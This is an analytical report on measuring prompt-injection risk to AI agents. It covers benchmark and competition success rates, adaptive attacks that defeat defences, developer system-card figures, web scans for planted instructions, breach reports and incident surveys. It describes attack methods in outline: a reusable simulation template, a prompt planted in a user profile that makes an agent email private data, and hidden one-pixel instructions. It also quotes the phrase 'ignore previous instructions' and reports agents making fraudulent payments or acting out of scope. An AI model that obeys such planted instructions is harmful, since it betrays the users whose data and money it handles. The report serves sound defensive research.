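The same data support several other rates. The 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all attempts, but 12.8% of the 67,634 attempts that participants submitted for judging. Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5% of attempts, but at least one attack succeeded against it in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%. The rule about concealment also lowers the published rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action about 16% of the time, and in about 53% of those cases its answer also met the remaining criteria. Multiplying the two gives the published 8.5%. A firm worried about a fraudulent payment would care about the 16%, because the money is lost even if the agent discloses the payment.

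Unlike a criminal, participants could read the whole conversation before writing their attack, and they knew the exact tool call they needed to provoke. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn, and warn against reading them as the frequency of real attacks. The warning is sound, but "upper bound" is too strong. The rates average over all participants, including beginners, and a few skilled people disproportionately influenced the results. One participant wrote a template that presents the agent's situation as a simulation with a control panel, and small variations of it worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. An attacker who started with that template could do much better than the average.

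### One attempt and many

Even if each attack has a low success rate, at least one is likely to succeed if an agent encounters enough of them. If each poisoned input succeeds independently with probability *p*, the probability of at least one success in *n* encounters is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 1%, this is about 10% for 10 encounters, about 63% for 100 and over 99% for 500.

Measured results don't follow this formula closely. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a Gray Swan benchmark for the model, which Anthropic released in November 2025. The right-hand column shows the result of applying the formula to the single-attempt rate.

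| Attempts | Measured success | Expected if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The measured rate rises more slowly because attempts are repeated on the same scenario. Attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios, while in others repeated attempts achieve little. Suppose half of all agents are immune to a certain email and the other half fall for it 2% of the time. The average is still 1%, but after 100 encounters the chance that a randomly chosen agent has failed is about 43%, compared with 63% if every agent fell for it 1% of the time.

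Attempts can also depend on each other in ways that help the attacker. An attacker who sees why one attempt failed can improve the next, so the probability of success rises with each attempt. Success against one agent also makes success against others more likely. Dziemian and colleagues re-ran the attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the competition, and they worked against each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. If a thousand firms use similar agents, an attacker might steal from many of them in a morning with one well-made email and from none with a poor one, so an average success rate conceals the risk of many simultaneous losses.

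The other unknown is *n*, the number of encounters. Dziemian and colleagues note that an agent may process thousands of outside inputs a day, but only the poisoned ones count as encounters. If the manager's agent reads 1,000 messages a day and one in 1,000 contains a suitable attack, it reaches 100 encounters in 100 days. If only one in 100,000 does, it takes about 27 years. Laboratory tests cannot measure this proportion because the researchers plant every attack.

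The success rate depends as much on the strength of the attacks as on their number. Single attempts against Opus 4.5 have had at least three different success rates. In the competition, 0.5% of all attempts succeeded. When Dziemian and colleagues ran a set of 2,679 attacks that had already beaten at least one model, 2.5% succeeded against Opus 4.5. The 4.7% in the table comes from attacks that the benchmark's makers considered "very strong". The model's settings may have varied between these tests, but the clearest difference is the selection of attacks. Selection also explains the high success rates from the 2025 competition. When *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* tested models on 4,700 of the best attacks, one attempt made the model break the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, and for most models ten attempts did so in nearly all of them.

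### Defences against attackers who adapt

A defence can do well against a fixed set of attacks just because they weren't designed to beat it. An attacker who learns that a filter blocks certain phrases will use different ones. A stranger who can only send one email may also have spent weeks testing it on his own copy of the agent. Kim and colleagues classify attackers by the access they have when the attack runs, and leave aside the access they had while preparing it.

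An attack is adaptive if the attacker tailors it to the defence. Shahriar and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Zhan and colleagues used adaptive attacks to get past all eight of the agent defences they tested. The attacks used techniques that other researchers had developed for chat models. One of these, GCG, uses the model's internal calculations to search for a string of characters that changes its response. Another, AutoDAN, produces successive generations of prompts and keeps the ones that work best. The study shows that the defences' earlier results were little guide to how well they would resist a determined attacker. It doesn't prove that any criminal could defeat them, because an outsider normally can't see inside a commercial model. Dziemian and colleagues cite more recent adaptive attacks that beat defences whose reported attack success rate was 0%.

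The easiest defence is to add a warning to the agent's instructions, but this seems to do little. Shahriar and colleagues report that safety prompts lowered the attack success rate by 1.22% on one benchmark for MCP tools, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. In another experiment, agents clicked on malicious pop-up windows 86% of the time on average, and telling them to ignore pop-ups did not help. Training the model to resist injection can do more, but it doesn't guarantee protection. In the indirect-injection competition, Meta's SecAlign 70B, which was trained this way, was in a group of openly available models that were generally easier to attack successfully than the Claude and GPT models.

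Safeguards around a model can make attacks succeed less often without stopping them entirely. SuperAlign, a blog that relayed figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), reports that attacks on an agent operating a computer screen succeeded 17.8% of the time at the first attempt. Within 200 attempts, the rate reached 78.6% without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them, a reduction of about a quarter. Attacks on the same model in a constrained coding environment succeeded 0% of the time, so for this model the environment made more difference than the safeguards did.

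AgentDojo found that defences which made agents less vulnerable also made them complete fewer tasks. In the hotel example, a rule that the agent must never act on a request in an email would protect the salary list, but it would also stop the agent from answering the hotel's question about the number of guests. Shahriar and colleagues report that stronger protection also takes more time and computing. Of the 66 papers in their survey that gave an attack success rate or a similar score as the main result, only 19 also reported how useful the agent remained under the same attack, so a buyer comparing two defences will usually lack that information.

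### The newest results from developers

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July, describes the model's tests and known risks. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the card's comparison of models on an indirect-injection benchmark. TechFeed says that Anthropic developed this benchmark with Gray Swan, UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and that it contains 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios of coding, tool use and screen operation. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in a separate test of browser agents across 129 scenarios.

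OpenAI built GPT-Red, an automated attacker, to find weaknesses in its own models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the results for the GPT-5.6 family from an update of 3 August 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026, reports that the share of attacks the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The table shows the share it did not resist, which is 100% minus each figure.

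| Model | Date of results | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% at one attempt, 2.0% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 24 July 2026 | Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% at one attempt, 5.5% within 15 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 24 July 2026 | Gray Swan benchmark | 16.5% within 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24 July 2026 | Gray Swan benchmark | 20.0% within 15 |
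| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | Browser test, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3 August 2026 | GPT-Red, indirect attacks | 3.77% on average |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | GPT-Red, indirect attacks | 0.21% on average |

Within each test, the improvement is large. GPT-Red's success rate fell by a factor of about 18 between Sol and Astra. Rates from different tests are not directly comparable. Sol's rate is 3.77% on one test and 20.0% on another, but the tests use different attacks and numbers of tries, so the difference does not mean that either figure is wrong. TechRepublic cautions that OpenAI's percentages are not the probability of a breach in a real deployment.

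The newest figures may overstate how well the models resist attack. OpenAI uses GPT-Red both to train its models and to evaluate them, so a model may have learned to resist this attacker in particular. Anthropic helped develop the benchmark on which its model came first. Gray Swan also gives developers the competition attacks aimed at their own models, and they can use these attacks in training. The results still show that models can learn to resist known kinds of attack, but they don't establish how well models would resist a kind that nobody has tried.

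The browser test recorded zero successes in 129 scenarios, but if these were independent trials of equal difficulty, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. Even a very low rate matters when attacks are repeated. At Astra's 0.21%, an attacker would have a 19% chance of at least one success in 100 independent encounters.

Successive cards are hard to compare because developers retire tests that have become too easy. OpenAI dropped two older injection tests for this reason, and the benchmark in the Opus 5 card replaced one based on the 2025 competition. Developers also differ in how much they disclose. VentureBeat compared publications from the time of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and found that Anthropic had published injection results for four kinds of agent, including for repeated attempts. OpenAI had given a single score for attacks through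 connected services, Meta had used AgentDojo, and Google had published no injection results for Gemini 3. OpenAI has since added the GPT-Red figures.

### What the tests cover

Researchers test some entry points far more than others. Shahriar and colleagues examined 74 papers that described how an attack reaches the agent, and 57% of them covered attacks through the user's query or the system prompt, which chat models also have. These attacks are the easiest to study because they require no tools, memory or second agent. Tool replies were the most common entry point specific to agents (24 papers), followed by web pages and other surroundings the agent observes (20) and retrieved documents (17). Only five papers covered attacks through messages between agents, and none covered attacks through the notes in which an agent reviews its own work before continuing.

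Benchmarks are even more concentrated on a few attack routes. Of 25 papers that measured vulnerabilities without introducing a new attack, 14 tested tool replies, nine tested the user's query, one tested long-term memory, and none tested messages between agents. The reasons are partly technical. AgentDojo, for example, clears the context between tasks, so it cannot test delayed attacks through memory. Many tests also simulate their tools. In one benchmark that used both real and simulated tools, agents failed in 32 ways under real execution and 16 in simulation. A low attack success rate on these benchmarks therefore provides little evidence about the security of an agent that has long-term memory, delegates to other agents or works with live systems.

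Almost all of this research assumes an attacker. In a rare exception with a known number of runs, UK AISI recorded unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs in summer 2026. The test settings were unlike ordinary use.

Kumar and colleagues, whose employer sells agent-security products, matched InjecAgent's 1,054 cases to the twelve deployment surfaces in their catalogue of public incidents. Based on the products the cases most resemble, they assigned 434 to workplace assistants, 434 to browser agents and 186 to coding agents. The other nine surfaces, including memory stores and systems of several agents, received none. The exact counts depend on this matching, because InjecAgent runs on a generic agent framework. Every case contains a planted instruction, so an agent that ignored all of them would get a perfect score, even though it could still make mistakes without being attacked, such as overpaying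 a supplier.

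## What has been observed in deployed systems

Field evidence covers parts of what laboratory tests can't show: how many agents firms run, how often those agents encounter planted instructions, and how many firms lose something as a result. Security companies count agents and MCP servers in their customers' systems, researchers search public web pages for planted instructions, and investigators record how intruders got into breached firms.

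### How many firms run agents

Snyk sells software that checks code for flaws. Its *2026 State of Agentic AI Adoption* (2026) uses data from more than 500 early adopters of Evo, a product that lists the AI components in a firm's code. About one in five had agent frameworks (ready-made code for building agents) or MCP servers in live use. The total number of AI components, including models, was three times the number of models.

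Salt Security, which sells protection for agents and the interfaces they call, looked for MCP-related infrastructure in hundreds of customer environments. It found some in 16.7% of them in January 2026 and 22% in August, according to ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own*. The percentages don't show whether existing customers adopted MCP or Salt gained customers who already had it.

The two results do not confirm each other just because both are near a fifth. Snyk scanned code, and it counted agent frameworks as well as MCP servers. Neither group of customers is a random sample of firms. Companies that try a new tool for finding AI in their code probably have more of it than most, which pushes Snyk's figure up. But a code scan misses an agent that an employee uses through a website, which pushes the figure down. Both vendors also have a commercial interest in showing that agents are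 spreading faster than firms can track them. The results depend heavily on the method. In Salt's own survey, 86% of respondents said their organisation used at least one agent.

Some AI use is missing from firms' inventories. The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), a yearly study by the telecommunications company Verizon, includes monitoring data from corporate devices. It classes 45% of employees as regular users of AI on those devices, up from 15% a year earlier. It also found that 67% of users reached AI services through accounts that did not belong to the company. The security blogger jcmunera (2026), in *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, highlights the report's finding that more than 15% of users at the average company had unauthorised AI extensions in their browsers. Most of this use is probably chat, not agents, but it suggests that an unregistered agent could easily go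 unnoticed.

Even a complete inventory would count only possible targets. A firm with one agent that searches product manuals would count the same as a firm with a thousand agents that pay suppliers.

### Exposed servers and malicious packages

Researchers can also count systems from outside, without a customer's help. Censys and Shodan are search services that contact internet addresses and record the responses. A researcher can search them for machines whose responses look like those of an MCP server or an agent's control page.

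Internet scans count exposed systems, not compromised ones. A firm may want its server to be public, and a server that responds to a scan may still require a password before it runs a tool. To find out whether a stranger could take data, a researcher would have to try taking it, and doing so without the owner's permission is an intrusion. Scans also miss servers behind a company's firewall, including those that an office mail agent would normally use.

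Malicious skills and packages are hard to count for a similar reason. Someone who finds a harmful skill in a public directory knows that it was published, but not whether anyone installed it. Even an installed skill may do nothing if the model never selects it.

In *M-Trends 2026* (2026), Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, describes a package attack it investigated. The attack came through npm, a public registry from which programmers download JavaScript packages, and put a program called QUIETVAULT on a victim's machine. QUIETVAULT checked whether the machine had AI command-line tools, which developers run by typing in a terminal. If it found any, it gave the tools a prepared prompt to search for configuration files. It then looked for access tokens for npm and for GitHub, a site where developers store code, and copied any it found to a public page.

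These attackers already controlled the machine and used the victim's AI tools to search it, so they did not need a doctored email. A survey of malicious skills would miss this case because the harmful code came in an ordinary package, while a survey of malicious packages might include it without recording that AI was involved. Attackers can also reach many systems through ordinary packages. According to jcmunera, a self-spreading program called Shai-Hulud compromised more than 500 npm packages in September 2025.

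### Instructions planted on the open web

The most detailed evidence on planted instructions is academic. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites), about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. It looked for 3,963 phrases, which included phrases from earlier research and reports, such as "ignore previous instructions", and variants made by swapping in synonyms.

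A match proves little by itself, because tutorials and news articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases. The team grouped similar matches, inspected them in context and kept 12,075 of 27,860. It accepted every match in an HTTP header, the technical information a server sends with a page, because such phrases have no ordinary reason to be there. The confirmed cases were on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000.

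Searches of Censys and Shodan found about 3,300 more cases on 1,757 hosts, many of which a web archive would never reach because no other page links to them. The searches were limited to pages with suspicious phrases, so they can't be used to estimate how common such pages are.

In the Common Crawl data, site operators had placed 81% of the instructions on their own sites. Another 18% were in material such as job postings and marketplace listings, and fewer than 2% were in comments and other user contributions.

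The most common instruction across all three sources was for the model to ignore its instructions and return random numbers (3,504 cases). Others were to write a story or an editorial, or to repeat the same text forever. About 4,000 cases were attempts to protect a site's content from AI systems, about 3,000 were attempts to identify AI bots, and about 1,500 were attempts to manipulate reputations, for example by telling the model to trust no other source on a topic. None of the ten templates found on the most pages included a request for private data or a payment.

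It is therefore hard to say what share was malicious. Reputation manipulation made up about a tenth of the 15,387 cases from all sources and is the clearest attempt to deceive an agent's user. A publisher that tells AI systems to stay away is defending its work, although the user still doesn't get the summary they asked for.

Khodayari and colleagues tested the planted instructions in 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised web pages. The models followed the instructions in at most 8% of trials, a rate reached by smaller models that received the page as plain text. When the input kept the page's structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%, apparently because the model could identify where a sentence came from, such as a hidden comment. These were controlled trials. The archive shows what site owners published, but not which agents visited or what they did.

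Combining the two measurements gives a rough estimate of the risk from such pages. An agent that read 1,000 pages a day, chosen at random from the archive, would meet a planted instruction about once every four months. If it obeyed 8% of these instructions, it would obey one about every four years, and at 1%, about every 34 years. In most cases, the damage would be a useless answer.

However, real agents don't choose pages at random, and one that screens job postings visits a kind of page where outsiders do plant instructions. More importantly, the search would miss the attack from the hotel, because no public archive contains the manager's inbox and the email can politely ask for the salary list without using any of the 3,963 phrases. The estimate applies to crude instructions left for any model that reads the page. A capable attacker with a particular victim in mind would word the instructions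 differently and put them somewhere this method doesn't search.

Google's threat researchers reported similar findings. They searched Common Crawl for known prompt injection patterns, then used Gemini and human reviewers to remove false positives, according to SecurityWeek. They found harmless pranks, attempts to deter AI agents, attempts to improve search rankings and helpful guidance, along with some attacks. Google left social media, where people have also seen prompt injections, for a separate study.

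Some of the pages told AI assistants to delete all the files on the user's machine. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google as saying that this simple attack was unlikely to succeed and that most authors seemed to be individuals running experiments or pranks. The same researchers measured a 32% increase in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026. This figure is hard to interpret without the counts, since it could mean a rise from 100 pages to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200.

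Forcepoint, a security company, also searched for planted instructions. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Forcepoint nor Google found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but Forcepoint thought that identical templates on several domains suggested organised tooling. That inference looks weak given the academic data. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of their cases, many of them apparently defences or jokes, and site owners could have copied them from one another.

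Check Point Research, part of another security company, uses data from its own products. It argues that longer attack texts are more typical of attacks through content and agents, and infers that indirect injection is becoming more important in practice. Length is indirect evidence at best, because a user can also paste a long attack into a chat window.

### What breach investigators record

Breach investigations begin with an event that harmed or exposed a real organisation. Verizon collected more than 31,000 incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, including more than 22,000 confirmed breaches. It counts an incident as a breach only if somebody unauthorised is known to have received data. Almost a hundred organisations contributed data, including police forces, forensic firms, cyber-insurance brokers and reinsurers. Mandiant's figures come from its own investigations in 2025, which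 took more than 500,000 hours.

Both publish how intruders first got in, where investigators could establish it.

| First way in | Verizon | Mandiant |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a software vulnerability | 31% | 32% |
| Phishing | 16% | 6% by email, 11% by voice |
| Stolen credentials | 13% | 9% |
| An invented story that wins the victim's trust | 6% | No separate figure |
| Access that another intruder had already gained | No separate figure | 10% |
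| Compromise of a third party | No separate figure | 5% |

Neither Verizon's report nor Mandiant's lists an attack on an AI agent as a way that attackers gain access. Verizon's has sections on North Korean IT workers and denial-of-service attacks, but none on attacks against agents. Mandiant's has a page on AI, which covers the QUIETVAULT case and attackers who use AI tools, steal credentials for AI applications or target companies that develop AI.

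This absence is some evidence that agents were not a major way for attackers to get into firms in 2025. If thousands of breaches had begun with an email containing instructions for an agent, investigators would probably have noticed a new pattern. It is much weaker evidence against a smaller number of such breaches, because the categories can hide an agent's part in a breach.

Suppose an attacker tricks a mail agent into sending him a salary list, and an analyst has to record the theft in Verizon's scheme for classifying incidents. The scheme has seven kinds of action: malware, hacking, social, misuse, physical, error and environmental. Neither "social" nor "hacking" clearly fits, because "social" means deceiving people and the attacker deceived a model, while "hacking" means getting around security mechanisms and the mail server approved every request. Whichever kind the analyst chooses,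 readers won't be able to tell from the published total that an agent sent the file.

Mandiant's definitions can also obscure an agent's role in a breach. Its "exploit" category covers only vulnerabilities with a CVE number, and a badly configured mail agent may not have one. Its "stolen credentials" category typically includes cases where the first sign of an intrusion is a login with a valid password. If an agent had leaked that password a month earlier and nobody had kept its logs, the investigation would begin with the login.

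Verizon acknowledges that it often lacks the details of a case because of secrecy and the difficulty of investigations. The second most common action in its breach data is "other", which covers hacking and malware it had too little information to classify. Investigators may also have no list of agents to check. In Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), consultants who assessed clients' AI projects report that the clients generally had no register of applications.

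The same report shows that firms' agents can be vulnerable even though investigators rarely name them. Mandiant's red teams used a permissions flaw to plant a prompt in another user's profile, which made the agent email private data to the team whenever that user logged in. Another team hid instructions in a one-pixel image. A person could not see them, but the model read and followed them. These were tests, so they show that the weaknesses existed in clients' applications but not that criminals had found them.

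Statements about AI in breach reports often concern attackers' use of AI rather than attacks on AI agents. Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year in which breaches were "the direct result of AI", but it is referring to attackers' tools. Verizon worked with Anthropic on data about 793 people or groups whom Anthropic had sanctioned for misusing its models between March 2025 and February 2026. Of the techniques they sought help with to get into a system, 44% involved phishing and 32% involved exploiting vulnerabilities, but these figures do not measure how often agents were attacked.

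### IBM's figures on attacks against AI

IBM's yearly study of breach costs is the only large source here that counts attacks on AI systems. In IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), roughly one in five of 602 organisations reported a breach involving an attack on AI models or applications. Breaches involving prompt injection cost $5.89 million on average, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. The breaches took place between March 2025 and February 2026, according to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026).

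IBM studied only organisations that had suffered a breach, so the share of all organisations that had such an attack must be lower than a fifth unless nearly every organisation suffered a breach. "AI models or applications" also includes chat models and systems that only make predictions, and IBM's account gives no separate number for agents.

The cost comparison is based on few cases. One-fifth of the 602 organisations is about 120, and only some of those had prompt injection. A few expensive breaches could explain much of the $900,000 difference. Firms that build complicated AI applications may also be larger, and large firms may lose more in any breach. The organisations supplied the information themselves, so this source is closer to a survey than Mandiant's investigations are. IBM also sells products that secure data and AI systems.

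IBM's one-in-five figure may be consistent with the absence of agents from the other two reports, because Mandiant records how intruders first got in, while IBM asks whether AI was involved. The causes in IBM's data often included compromised APIs, vulnerable applications and misconfigured cloud services. If an intruder exploits a flaw in an ordinary web server and then steals data from an AI application, Mandiant could record an exploit and IBM could record an AI-related breach.

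### Whether attackers still prefer older methods

According to Pustozerova and colleagues, most attackers rely on phishing, stolen credentials or a compromised supplier because these methods cost less and work more reliably than a sophisticated attack tuned to a particular model. They cite studies from 2023 and 2024, before most firms had agents. Newer data support the main point, but the list of preferred methods is out of date.

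Software vulnerabilities are now the most common way in for attackers in both Verizon's and Mandiant's breach reports. According to jcmunera, they rose from 20% to 31% in a year in Verizon's data, overtaking credential abuse. In Mandiant's investigations, email phishing fell from 22% in 2022 to 6% in 2025, while voice phishing became the second most common way in. The reported rate of supply-chain compromise depends on the definition. A third party was involved in 48% of breaches in Verizon's data, which counts any breach in which a supplier's product or service played a part, but was the first way in for only 5% of those Mandiant investigated.

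The claim also concerns a narrow class of attack. An attack "optimised against the target model" takes technical skill and often many trials, like the adaptive attacks that researchers use against defences. The hotel email needs neither and is closer to phishing, except that a model reads it. It could cost almost nothing to send. Evidence that criminals don't bother with sophisticated attacks on models is therefore little help in judging whether they would try this one. The web searches are more relevant because they looked for attacks in plain language. They found many low-effort attempts, but most were pranks or defences and few were attempts at theft.

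Attackers' current methods also depend on which systems are available to attack. If only a fifth of firms ran agents and attacks on agents made up 1% of all breaches, they would make up 5% of breaches at firms with agents, assuming firms with and without agents were breached equally often. The 1% figure would therefore understate the risk to firms with agents. Attackers can also combine old and new methods, as those behind QUIETVAULT did when they got in through a compromised package and then used the victim's AI tools.

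The data in the three breach studies end in October 2025 (Verizon), December 2025 (Mandiant) and February 2026 (IBM). Firms appear to have kept adding MCP servers after that, according to Salt's figures. If attackers turned to agents in the spring or summer of 2026, the breach studies would not show it until their 2027 editions, and only if investigators recorded that an agent was involved.

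## What surveys say about how many organisations have had incidents

Since 2025, security and software companies have sponsored many surveys that ask the people who run AI agents whether anything has gone wrong. These surveys can capture incidents that breach investigators miss, because investigators learn of an agent's part in a theft only if a victim calls them in and someone keeps the logs. The share of respondents who report an incident ranges from about a fifth to more than nine-tenths. This share is a prevalence, so a firm with fifty incidents counts the same as a firm with one.

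The lowest figure comes from *The State of AI Agent Security 2026* (2026) by NeuralTrust, which sells security for agents. Two high figures come from the business-software company ServiceNow, whose results appear in ITPro's *88% of UK firms have had an “agentic security incident”* and, for India, in ETV Bharat's *Majority Of Indian Firms Hit By AI Agent Incident* (2026). Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents, also reports 88%. The middle of the range includes surveys by Salt Security, the non-profit industry body Cloud Security Alliance (2026) and the news outlet VentureBeat, which published its results as *The agent security gap*.

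| Survey | Field date | Respondents | What they reported | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralTrust | August–September 2025 | 164 security and data leaders | "Has your organization experienced a security incident related to AI agents?" | 19.5% |
| Gravitee | December 2025 | 750 technology executives in the US and UK | "Experienced or suspected" an agent-related security or data privacy incident | 88% |
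| Cloud Security Alliance, for Token Security | January 2026 | 418 IT and security professionals | At least one agent-related incident | 65% |
| VentureBeat | June 2026 | 107 people at organisations with more than 100 staff | A confirmed incident, or a near-miss caught before harm | 18% confirmed, 36% near-miss |
| Salt Security | 2026 | More than 380 security and technology professionals | "Confirmed or suspected" an agent action that "wasn't intended, expected, or authorized" | 49.8% |
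| ServiceNow, UK | 2026 | Cybersecurity leaders, number not given | An agent-related security incident | 88% |
| ServiceNow, India | 2026 | Security leaders, 500 in the survey | An AI agent security incident | 92% |

Only the first row gives the question as it appeared in the questionnaire. The others describe the result in the words of the sponsor or a news outlet. NeuralTrust's question has no time limit, while the rest cover the past year. Limiting it to the past year could only have lowered its 19.5%, so the gap between the first row and the others may be wider than it looks.

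Chance can't explain a gap this large. If these were random samples, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points either way for NeuralTrust and about 2 for Gravitee. The surveys must differ in their questions or their respondents.

### What respondents had to report

Suppose the office manager's mail agent sends the salary list to the wrong colleague, who notices and deletes it. A respondent to Salt's survey would have to report this, because nobody intended it. A respondent to NeuralTrust's survey might decide that a misdirected internal email is not a security incident. If the agent had only drafted the message and the manager had stopped it, a respondent to VentureBeat's survey could report a near-miss.

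Strict and loose measures give different figures even within one survey. In VentureBeat's survey, 18% of organisations (19 of them) had a confirmed incident, and 54% had a confirmed incident or a near-miss. A survey by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) for the security company Cequence shows a similar pattern. Global Security Mag's *New Cequence & EMA Research* reports that 65% of organisations had seen an agent act outside its intended scope. The action had a measurable effect on the business in 29% of all organisations surveyed, and the other 36% caught it first.

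Salt's survey shows how much including suspected cases can raise a figure, though on a different question. According to ITPro, a third of respondents had found an unauthorised or misconfigured MCP server in the past year, but 54% had confirmed or suspected one. If suspicion adds as much to reports of incidents, some of Gravitee's 88% only suspected an incident. Gravitee's examples are also broad. They include agents that acted on outdated or incomplete information, which may be a serious error but which many security teams would not log.

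The password-management company 1Password surveyed 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US firms in May and June 2026, and Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* (2026) gives three results for the developers among them:

- 33% of those who used agents said their company had had a breach or security incident tied to "non-human identities" with too many permissions.
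- 47% had seen an agent take an unintended action after it followed instructions buried in a web page, document, email or tool output.
- Nearly three-quarters had seen some unintended consequence, ranging from inaccurate output to a data leak.

Any of these figures could have become a headline about agent incidents, but even the strictest doesn't cover only agents, because a non-human identity is any account that software uses, including an ordinary backup script's. The 47% is the only figure here that comes close to measuring how often indirect prompt injection works outside a laboratory. It is high compared with the rates from the web searches, but it may include buried instructions that didn't come from an attacker. For example, a coding agent also follows instructions in a document when it reads a project's installation notes and installs a package the developer didn't want. 1Password's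 head of product says that agents often carry out a request faithfully, with dangerous results.

Of the roughly 272 respondents who reported an incident in the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 61% named data exposure, 43% operational disruption and 35% financial losses, and none said there was no material business impact. This last result is surprising in a group this large, because the US government's definition of an incident doesn't require a loss, and in EMA's survey more than half of the organisations whose agents had gone out of scope saw no measurable effect. The Alliance's respondents may have counted only events that had already done damage. Or they may have ticked the closest item on a list, and "data exposure" would fit even the salary list that a colleague deleted. The result is therefore weak evidence that agent incidents always do harm, but it does suggest that the Alliance's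 65% and EMA's 65% measure different things.

Surveys that use a strict term such as "breach" can still produce high figures. Enterprise DNA reports that 88.4% of 750 IT leaders surveyed by the software company AvePoint had at least one agent-related security breach in the past year. The figure for generative AI in general was almost the same, at 89.5%. Many respondents may not have separated the two, so they might have counted an employee pasting customer records into a chat model as an agent breach. They may also have used "breach" more loosely than Verizon's reports, which require that someone unauthorised is known to have received data.

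The highest figure comes from a study by Economist Enterprise (2026), supported by the data-security company Rubrik. Of more than 800 business decision-makers, 98% said their organisation had experienced a "disruptive agent-related incident". These incidents need not have involved security, and because almost all respondents reported one, the result can't be used to distinguish well-run firms from careless ones.

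### Who answered

Some surveys include organisations that have no agents, which could hardly have had an agent incident. In NeuralTrust's survey, 46% had not started using agents, 40% had a pilot or proof of concept, 10% had agents in production and 4% were extending them across departments. If none of the 46% had an incident, the 19.5% that did make up 36% of the organisations that had at least started using agents. On the same assumption, Salt's 49.8% becomes 58% of the organisations that used an agent.

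ServiceNow's UK respondents were at the other extreme, with just over half of their firms running between 100 and 999 agents and another 38% running 1,000 or more. A firm with a thousand agents has far more chances to experience an incident than a firm with one pilot, so ServiceNow could find incidents at a much larger share of firms than NeuralTrust did, even if each agent were equally safe. The headline "88% of UK firms" is also misleading, because most UK businesses have fewer than ten employees and very few can be running a hundred agents.

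Larger organisations may be more likely to have incidents, regardless of how many agents they use. VentureBeat found an incident or near-miss at 49% of organisations with 101 to 1,000 employees and at 63% of larger ones. But only about 35 of its respondents worked at the larger organisations, so the difference could easily be due to chance. If larger organisations do have more incidents, that would raise Gravitee's figure, because it surveyed only firms with at least 250 staff.

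The respondents' jobs differ too. Gravitee surveyed chief information officers, vice-presidents of engineering and heads of platform, while 1Password's figures above come from developers. It is unclear which group would report more incidents. Developers watch agents at work and see small errors that never reach executives, but executives may hear about incidents from every department.

Sources also differ on how many people Gravitee surveyed. Gravitee's *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms* reports that the polling company Opinion Matters surveyed 750 people, 500 in the US and 250 in the UK. OODA Loop's *Most enterprises can’t stop stage-three AI agent threats, VentureBeat survey finds* gives the same 88% but attributes it to 919 "executives and practitioners". This broader description suggests that the larger number includes technical staff from outside the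 executive sample, or comes from a separate exercise. Neither source explains the difference, but 750 is safer to cite because it comes with a method. The sample behind ServiceNow's Indian figure is also unclear. ETV Bharat describes a survey of 500 security leaders and then refers to "the Indian security leaders surveyed", without specifying whether all 500 were in India.

How respondents were recruited could matter more than any of this. VentureBeat states that its sample is self-selected and not a probability sample (one in which every organisation has a known chance of selection). People who have just dealt with an incident have more reason to fill in a questionnaire about incidents. If 20% of organisations had had an incident, and their staff were three times as likely to respond as staff elsewhere, 43% of respondents would report one. Nobody can correct for this bias without knowing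 who chose not to respond.

Survey dates explain less of the variation in these figures than expected. The figures don't rise in date order, although incidents should have become more common as agents spread quickly between summer 2025 and autumn 2026. Gravitee's 88% came four months after NeuralTrust's 19.5%, and VentureBeat's 18% for confirmed incidents came six months after Gravitee's figure.

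### From 20% to 75% by changing the question

The calculation below roughly combines some of these differences. It starts from NeuralTrust's figure and changes only the base and the wording, using proportions from the other surveys.

| Change | Share answering yes |
|---|---|
| NeuralTrust's respondents, all organisations | 19.5% |
| Only organisations that have at least begun a pilot | 36% |
| Near-misses also count | 64% |
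| Suspicions also count | 75% |

The second row assumes that organisations without agents had no incidents. The third row moves 44% of the remaining organisations from no to yes, because 44% of VentureBeat's respondents without a confirmed incident reported a near-miss. The last row does the same using Salt's question about MCP servers, where 31% of those who had not found one suspected one.

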